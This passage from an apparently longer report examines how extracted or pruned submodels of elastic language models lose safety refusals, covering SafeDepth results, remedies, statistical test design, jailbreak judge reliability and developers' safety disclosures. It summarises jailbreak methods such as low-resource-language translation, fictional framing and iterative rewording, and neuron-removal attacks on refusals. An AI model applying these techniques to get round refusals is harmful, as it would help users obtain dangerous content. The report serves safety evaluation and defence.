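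This search is slow. For a 50-token prompt, testing all 32 layers and then every token at one promising layer requires generating 82 complete answers. The search happens during training, so users don't have to wait for it.

### What SafeDepth achieved

All figures are percentages. The first five rows are unsafe-response rates, and the next two are false-refusal rates.

| | Full depth | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
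|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 8.33 | 41.67 | 30.21 |
| HarmBench | 3.77 | 11.95 | 5.72 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | 9.00 | 55.44 | 25.25 |
| JailbreakBench attacks | 4.50 | 41.00 | 21.00 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.32 | 1.60 | 0.92 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts | 21.88 | 5.47 | 8.59 |
| XSTest | 4.40 | 12.00 | 4.00 |
| MMLU accuracy | 66.95 | 65.52 | 58.79 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 70.36 | 65.66 | 66.64 |

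On WildJailbreak, SafeDepth gave 29 unsafe answers out of 96, compared with 40 for FlexiDepth. This closed about a third of the gap between FlexiDepth and the full-depth model, though with so few answers the improvement could be due to chance. SafeDepth's unsafe-response rate was still more than three times the full-depth rate.

The test on human-written jailbreaks is better evidence. It seems to have used 1,600 prompts, and SafeDepth closed about two thirds of the gap. SafeDepth's safety training used WildJailbreak prompts but none from HarmBench, so the improvement carried over to a different source of attacks. False refusals on XSTest also fell from 30 out of 250 to 10, so the model wasn't simply refusing more often.

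SafeDepth also lost eight points on MMLU, while FlexiDepth lost less than two. Li and Harris don't report MMLU for the version without safety training, so the loss could come from that training or from skipping more layers. On GSM8K, SafeDepth used 30% less computation than the full-depth model, and FlexiDepth used 14% less.

FlexiDepth is an imperfect comparison because the two systems differ in more than their safety training. Li and Harris also removed parts of SafeDepth one at a time:

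| | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | False refusals, XSTest | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDepth | 30.21% | 4.00% | 66.64% |
| Without safety phase | 46.80% | 15.20% | 67.78% |
| Without skip adapters | 39.20% | 16.40% | 4.02% |
| Without stored keys and values | 68.80% | 66.00% | 0.83% |

Some of the drop from 46.80% to 30.21% may come from easier prompts rather than the safety phase, because the two figures probably come from different sets of prompts. The first equals 117 out of 250 and the second equals 29 out of 96, and neither percentage is possible with the other number of prompts.

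The XSTest result doesn't have this problem. Both figures are consistent with a set of 250 prompts, with 38 false refusals before the safety phase and 10 after. The safety phase therefore clearly improved the model's behaviour on harmless questions, but its effect on harmful ones is less certain. The phase added about 5% to the computation and lowered the GSM8K score by about one point.

A developer could use SafeDepth's search to choose which layers to keep in a submodel, although SafeDepth itself doesn't produce an extractable one. They could remove each layer in turn, generate complete answers to harmful prompts, and keep the layers whose removal makes the answers unsafe. NVIDIA instead ranks layers by their effect on ordinary text.

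### Keeping the parts that refusals need

Some pruning methods already try to protect safety in this way. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio et al., 2025) uses a method that chooses which channels to remove while the model is running. It first records which channels are most active on harmful prompts. Before pruning, it does a quick partial run to check whether the new prompts look more like harmful or harmless ones. If they look harmful, it reserves 30% of the channels for those most active on harmful prompts.

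With 30% of the channels pruned, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 38% under the original pruning method and 32% under random pruning. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B also refused more. In the results table, Llama's agreement with the unpruned model's decisions rose from 62% to 74%, although the paper's text gives the starting figure as 57.5%. About a quarter of the pruned model's decisions still differed from the unpruned model's.

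*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* reports a larger improvement, with the refusal rate on one set of harmful prompts rising from 55.7% to 93.2%. But its method removes weights to make a model safer, not to make it much smaller. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) repairs pruned models that process images and text. It finds the attention heads that matter most for safety and restores the important neurons within them.

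Patel and colleagues' method changes a model's channels when a prompt looks harmful. An extracted submodel can't do this, but it could always include the neurons that refusals depend on. NVIDIA could move these neurons to the front when it ranks neurons before elastic training, so that every size includes them. According to Ying and colleagues, *NeuroStrike* removed fewer than 0.6% of the neurons in the layers it targeted. At that rate, NVIDIA would need to reserve at most about 86 places in a layer of 14,336 neurons.

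Reserving neurons would add little overhead to training with a safety loss, but it would be a poor substitute for that loss. The reserved neurons still depend on inputs from parts of the network that the slice may have lost.

### Sending doubtful requests to the full model

A developer can also leave the submodel unchanged and send doubtful requests to the full model. If the full model is already on the device, this takes no extra storage, because the submodel's weights are part of it, but it does take more working memory. Star Elastic's 30-billion-parameter model needs 18.7 GB in its 4-bit format, compared with 8.0 GB for the 12-billion-parameter submodel.

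At 4 bits per weight, Gemma 3n's full model takes about 2 GB and E2B about 1 GB, based on the parameter counts given earlier. If the full model doesn't fit on the phone, the request has to go to a server. That requires a connection and means the most sensitive requests leave the phone.

The result depends on how well the system recognizes doubtful requests:

unsafe-response rate = c × full model's rate + (1 − c) × submodel's rate

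Here c is the share of harmful requests that the system sends to the full model. If the full model's rate is 5%, the submodel's is 12%, and c is 90%, the combined rate is 5.7%. The actual rate would be higher if disguised requests get past both the detector and the submodel, because the submodel would then receive the requests it handles worst.

The full model should also reread the whole request instead of continuing from the submodel's stored state. NVIDIA's researchers found that continuing from the stored state of its 6-billion-parameter submodel lowered a 12-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, only from 90.9% to 90.2%. But they didn't test refusals, and FlexiDepth stayed unsafe when it ran every layer while answering but not while reading the request.

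Speculative decoding needs no detector, because the full model checks every token before the user sees it. With the standard acceptance rule, each answer has exactly the same probability as if the full model had written it, so the answers are as safe as the full model's. Godey and Artzi's 3-billion-parameter model ran 20 to 40% faster this way than on its own. The phone still has to hold and run the full model, so this method doesn't save memory.

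### Adding a safety classifier

A separate classifier can check requests or answers regardless of how the submodel behaves. A classifier with 1 billion parameters would take up about 0.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, about half as much as E2B, and would have to process every request. A linear probe on the submodel's activations adds almost no computation or memory, but it needs retraining for each submodel size. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) proposes small added modules as another alternative to a full guard model.

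Any classifier that blocks harmful requests will also block some harmless ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it would flag 900 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. Blocking every flagged request would annoy many users. If the full model answers the flagged requests instead, a false alarm only makes the answer slower and uses more battery.

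## How should submodels be tested, and what do developers test before release?

Someone has to check that any remedy works in the submodel people will run. The basic test is to give the same harmful prompts to the full model and the submodel and examine every prompt on which they behave differently. This requires few resources, but it takes more prompts than many studies of refusals have used, and the result depends heavily on how the tester judges the answers.

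Google and NVIDIA both publish capability scores for each size of their models. Their technical papers don't do the same for safety.

### The same prompts for both models

Suppose a tester gives 1,000 harmful prompts to both models, using greedy decoding to remove the effect of random sampling, and sorts the answers into three kinds:

| | Submodel refuses | Submodel gives a harmful answer | Submodel writes incoherent text |
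|---|---|---|---|
| Full model refuses (950 prompts) | 890 | 40 | 20 |
| Full model gives a harmful answer (50 prompts) | 8 | 40 | 2 |

The unsafe-response rate is 5% for the full model and 8% for the submodel. The table also shows that 40 of the submodel's 80 harmful answers are new. A tester can read those 40 to see whether they share a topic or jailbreak style. Ten of the full model's failures disappeared, but in two of those cases the submodel only wrote nonsense.

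If slicing had no overall effect, new failures and repaired ones would be about equally common, like heads and tails. In 50 coin tosses, a split as uneven as 40 to 10 turns up less than once in 10,000 tries. The same counts give the size of the rise:

rise = (new failures − repaired failures) / prompts

margin of error = 1.96 × √(new + repaired − (new − repaired)² / prompts) / prompts

Here the rise is 3.0 percentage points, give or take 1.4.

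### How many prompts?

A common target is 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real rise of a given size four times out of five. To detect a rise from 5% to 8%, a tester who gives each model its own set of prompts needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055 prompts per model

Using the same prompts for both models can reduce this number a lot. The formula becomes:

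(1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of changed decisions − 0.03²) / 0.03²

| New failures | Repaired failures | Changed decisions | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 3% | 254 |
| 4% | 1% | 5% | 428 |
| 5.5% | 2.5% | 8% | 689 |
| 7.6% | 4.6% | 12.2% | 1,055 |

The bottom row describes two models that fail independently, so testing both on the same prompts doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed. A submodel and its full model probably agree more often than that. But the tester doesn't know in advance what share of decisions will change, so it is safest to plan for about 1,000 prompts.

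A perfect score is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A submodel with a true unsafe-response rate of 1% has a 5% chance of answering 300 prompts without a failure. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

Results for individual topics are less certain because each topic gets only some of the prompts. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists five kinds of content that Google's policies aim to prevent, including hate speech and dangerous instructions. If 1,000 prompts are spread evenly over five topics, each gets 200, and finding no violations in 200 prompts is compatible with a true violation rate of 1.5%.

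### What counts as a pass?

The developer should set the largest acceptable rise before running the test. The submodel passes only if the whole margin of error lies below that limit.

Treating "no significant difference" as a pass is a common mistake, because almost any submodel would pass a small enough test. Suppose a tester uses 100 prompts and finds five new failures and two repaired ones. The failure rate has risen by 3 percentage points, give or take 5, so the difference isn't significant, but the true rise could be as large as 8 points.

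If the limit is 2 percentage points and the two models are equally safe but disagree on 4% of prompts, the test needs about 784 prompts to give the submodel an 80% chance of passing.

A limit of two percentage points allows up to 20,000 additional harmful answers per million harmful requests. A developer might accept that for insults but not for instructions on making a nerve agent, so the limits can differ by topic.

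Test prompts should not come from the safety training data, because a submodel may do well on familiar requests and badly on new ones. A developer who tests many candidates and keeps the best should retest it on fresh prompts, since some candidates will pass by luck.

### False refusals, loops and lost ability

The tester also needs a second set of prompts: harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 250 of these. If the full model wrongly refuses 4% of them, 250 prompts are enough to detect a doubling to 8% in the submodel, but only if the two models disagree on no more than about 5% of the prompts. If each model were tested on separate prompts, the same test would need about 550 per model.

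Software can detect most looping by counting repeated phrases and the answers that reach the length limit. Li and Harris reported loop rates alongside unsafe-response rates. Without the loop rates, the damage to the ShortGPT model would have been much harder to recognize.

Ordinary capability benchmarks help too, but a closer check is to ask for harmless instructions of the same length and difficulty as the harmful ones, such as how to make soap from lye. If the submodel can't explain that, its failure to explain how to make a bomb is weak evidence of safety. The developer should then expect the unsafe-response rate to rise if later training makes the submodel more capable.

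### Who judges the answers?

A thousand answers per model is a lot to read, so most testers use an automatic judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an October 2026 study, showed how much the choice matters. They ran eight attacks on three full-size models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways:

- Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
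- A classifier trained on human preferences gives each answer a risk score.
- A rubric judge, in this case the language model Qwen3-30B, follows written instructions to check whether the answer refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

One of the attacks translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the answer back into English. Its measured success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such answers as successes because they contain no refusal phrase.

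No judge was consistently the strictest. An attack that hides the request inside a science-fiction story never succeeded according to the classifier but succeeded 37.3% of the time according to the rubric. The team had no human labels for the individual answers, so they couldn't tell which judge was right in each case.

This matters for submodels because smaller models may produce more incoherent text. In the table of 1,000 prompts, keyword matching would count the submodel's 22 incoherent answers as failures, giving it a failure rate of 10.2% instead of 8%. With a more damaged submodel, safety could appear to collapse under one judge and improve under another.

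Rubrics have a weakness of their own. The published scoring method behind the study's rubric rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5 and combines them:

score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

A refusal scores zero, and an attack counted as successful in the study if it scored above 0.5. An answer rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5, so a harmful but vague answer counts as a failed attack. A submodel that complies more often but writes less precisely could therefore look safer than the full model. Reporting refusals and harmful detail separately avoids this problem.

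Using the same prompts for both models makes human checking practical. In the example, the two models gave different kinds of answer on only 70 of the 1,000 prompts, and a person can read those in a day. The person should also read a random sample of the other 930, since the judge may have made the same mistake about both models.

Random judging errors also create false changes. If the judge mislabels 2% of answers, results will appear to change on about 4% of prompts even if both models always make the same decision and differ only in wording. These errors mostly cancel out in the overall rise in failures, but they make the list of new failures less reliable.

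### Asking more than once

Greedy decoding is good for comparing individual decisions, but most people use chatbots with random sampling and can ask again. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 50 harmful requests without any attack. With one answer per request, all three judges gave it a failure rate of zero. With 100 answers per request at a common default setting, the rubric judge counted a failure on half of the requests, and keyword matching counted one on every request.

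If each attempt independently has a chance p of producing a harmful answer, then:

chance of at least one harmful answer in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose extraction raises the chance of a harmful answer on each attempt from 0.1% to 1%. A test with one answer per prompt would barely show the change, but the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts rises from 10% to 63%.

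The judge's errors accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would flag 63% of requests at least once in 100 attempts, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. A person should therefore read the answers that decide the result.

Repeated answers also can't replace a varied set of prompts. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts give 1,000 answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If their correlation is 0.5, the 1,000 answers provide about as much information about the overall rate as single answers to 180 different prompts (1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)).

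### Fair attacks

An attack test has to give the full model and the submodel the same number of attempts. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that repeatedly rewords the request beat a science-fiction attack by 32 percentage points. When they allowed each attack five answers per request, which was far fewer than the rewording attack had before and more than the science-fiction attack had, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points.

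Testing the submodel and the full model with the same number of attack attempts may still understate the submodel's danger, because the submodel takes less computation to run. If it needs half as much per answer, an attacker with a fixed amount of computation can try about twice as often. The tester can report success rates both for equal attempts and for equal computation.

In the rewording attack, the target model also rewrote the prompts. Testing a weak submodel this way would make it look safer than it is, because it would be worse than the full model at writing attacks. A separate model should write the attacks on both.

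Finally, the tester should try every prompt that broke the full model on the submodel, and every prompt that broke the submodel on the full model. This shows whether attacks already in circulation for one model will also work on the other. Testing each model only with attacks tailored to it would not show this.

### Which submodels?

The phone maker from the first section has the easiest testing job because it ships only one submodel. It needs to test only that submodel, in the exact format installed on the phone.

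NVIDIA limits the number of models to test by offering only the sizes it trained. Google's Mix'n'Match allows far too many combinations to test them all, but Google could start with the in-between models that its tool recommends, since people are most likely to use those.

Random sampling can provide some assurance about the rest. If a developer picks 59 submodels at random and all of them meet the safety limit, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all possible submodels would fail, assuming the test never passes an unsafe one. But submodels picked this way are nearly always medium-sized, so the developer should draw a separate sample of 59 for each range of sizes, or 295 submodels for five ranges.

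A quick first check could narrow down which submodels need the full test. For each harmful prompt, one pass through a submodel gives the probability that its answer opens with a refusal. The developer can run this check on thousands of submodels and then fully test those with the lowest probabilities. It should also test some that look risky, such as those with narrow feed-forward blocks about a third of the way up the network, where Zong and colleagues found the weights that restored the most refusals.

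Even a good sample leaves some submodels untested, and a user may extract one of them. Users should therefore treat any size that isn't on the developer's tested list as a new model.

### Switching sizes within an answer

Star Elastic allows a model of one size to write the reasoning and a model of another size to write the answer. To test such a pair, the tester should run each prompt through the first model alone, the second model alone, and the pair. If each model refuses alone but the pair gives a harmful answer, the switch between models is the likely cause.

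Tests should also cover short, medium and unlimited reasoning. NVIDIA's method can stop the first model's reasoning at a preset limit, such as 2,000 tokens, and make the second model answer from what the first has written so far. On a difficult request, the first model might hit the limit before its reasoning arrives at a refusal.

Safety may also depend on how one model takes over from another. In their experiments, Taghibakhshi and colleagues recomputed the stored state at every switch, so the second model processed the request again with its own weights. They also report that stored states are similar enough across model sizes for one model to continue directly from another's, which would save time. The two methods need separate safety tests, because FlexiDepth's results suggest that continuing from a smaller model's stored state could weaken refusals.

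Few people can run these tests for now, because switching sizes within one answer requires custom software. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, doesn't yet support it, according to the model card quoted in *NVIDIA Nemotron Elastic*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum.

Testing every configuration would take little computing time. Star Elastic has nine models, plus six ordered pairs of sizes in each of the three numerical formats, for a total of 27 configurations. The largest and slowest model generates 2,178 tokens per second on a single RTX Pro 6000 workstation card. If each answer takes about 12,000 tokens, as on the GPQA science questions, that model would answer 1,000 prompts in about an hour and a half. Running 1,000 prompts on each of the 27 configurations would take less than two days, not counting the time for judging and any delay from switching.

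### What Google discloses

Google's developer guide for Gemma 3n, by Sanseviero and Ballantyne, gives E4B's score on LMArena, a ranking based on people's votes between anonymous chatbots. It also charts MMLU scores for the sizes between E2B and E4B, but it gives no safety results for any size.

Google tested the Gemma 4 models for safety using both automated tests and human evaluators. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* calls policy violations "minimal" but gives no rates, so the word could cover 0.2% for one size and 1% for another. The report gives much more detail on capability. For example, E4B scored 50.9% on a test of following connections through a very long text, and E2B scored 4.1%.

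In the same section, Google says that Gemma 4 is significantly safer than Gemma 3 and 3n while keeping unjustified refusals low. Google could hardly make that comparison without safety results for at least one size of Gemma 3n, so someone may have run the test even though the Gemma 4 report gives no figure. Without that figure, outsiders can't use the report to compare E2B with E4B.

### What NVIDIA discloses

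NVIDIA's researchers tested capability thoroughly in their two papers on elastic models. For Nemotron Elastic, Taghibakhshi and colleagues ran each benchmark 4 to 16 times for all three model sizes and averaged the results. The headline averages in both papers cover mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, and those for Star Elastic also cover instruction following. Neither paper includes refusal in its headline averages.

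Taghibakhshi and colleagues also measured all nine Star Elastic models and found that the lower-precision versions kept between 97.1% and 100.3% of the original average accuracy. They kept the version of the 4-bit model with the best benchmark scores across the sizes. If two candidates had similar scores but one refused less reliably, this procedure would not have detected the difference.

The model card for the first elastic release, NVIDIA's *Nemotron Elastic 12B*, warns about safety more directly than the papers do. It restricts the model to research and development, says the model "demonstrates weakness to alignment-breaking attacks", and advises users to add guardrails. The card doesn't say how NVIDIA found the weakness, how large it is, or whether the 6-billion-parameter submodel is more vulnerable than the full model. Its accuracy chart shows versions saved before reinforcement learning,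 so even the capability scores may not describe the final assistant a company would ship.

The card also lists about 52,000 items of synthetic safety data used to train the original model, out of roughly 36 million items of synthetic data of the same kind, or about one in 700. (The column is labeled "tokens", but the numbers look like counts of examples.) NVIDIA may have used a different proportion for distillation. If the proportion was similar, harmful requests were a small part of what the submodels learned from, which is a good reason to test the submodels.

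The safety card for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the parent model of the newer family, lists two collections that NVIDIA used to evaluate content safety, one public and one internal, but gives no scores. NVIDIA also warns that jailbreaks and other untrusted text may weaken the parent's safety alignment, and recommends guardrails. These statements are about the parent and don't automatically apply to the elastic models that NVIDIA made from it.

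| Model family | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n, developer guide | MMLU scores by size | No results in the guide |
| Gemma 4, probably not nested | Scores by size | Tested at all sizes, no rates given |
| Nemotron Elastic, paper and card | Scores by size | Warns of weakness to attacks, no rates given |
| Star Elastic, paper | Scores by size | Not among the main benchmarks |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, parent's safety card | Not covered | Names two test sets, no scores given |

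For Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 Nano, the developers ran safety tests but didn't report the numbers. It isn't clear whether NVIDIA ran such tests on its submodels at all. A company that wants to use Gemma 4 or Nemotron 3 Nano can therefore ask for existing results, but it may have to test the NVIDIA submodels itself. In its card for Nemotron Elastic, NVIDIA also tells companies to do additional testing of their own before deployment.

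### Can tests of the full model count for a submodel?

European rules already contain a version of this idea. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote a safety and security chapter that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026.

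Under the Code, independent outside evaluators must normally test a model. A developer can skip this step if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to another one that already complies. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, that judgement depends on comparable benchmark performance and similar architecture. Usually only the company that made both models has the necessary information. According to the artificialintelligenceact.eu overview, developers also don't have to publish summaries for models that are similarly safe or safer.

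Today's elastic models are almost certainly too small to need these exemptions, though a nested submodel looks like an ideal candidate for them. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, which pose "systemic risk". A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of such models from 2025.

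The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter per token. NVIDIA trained the 12-billion-parameter original of Nemotron Elastic on about 20 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or a seventh of the threshold. A 4-billion-parameter model would need more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

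The exemption would matter if a company made one of its largest models elastic. The company could argue that outside evaluators needn't test a submodel because it has the same architecture as the full model and scores no higher on any benchmark. The argument is reasonable for dangerous knowledge, because a submodel with less knowledge of chemistry is less help to someone making a weapon. It is much weaker for refusals, because FlexiDepth kept most of Llama's benchmark scores but gave harmful answers far more often.
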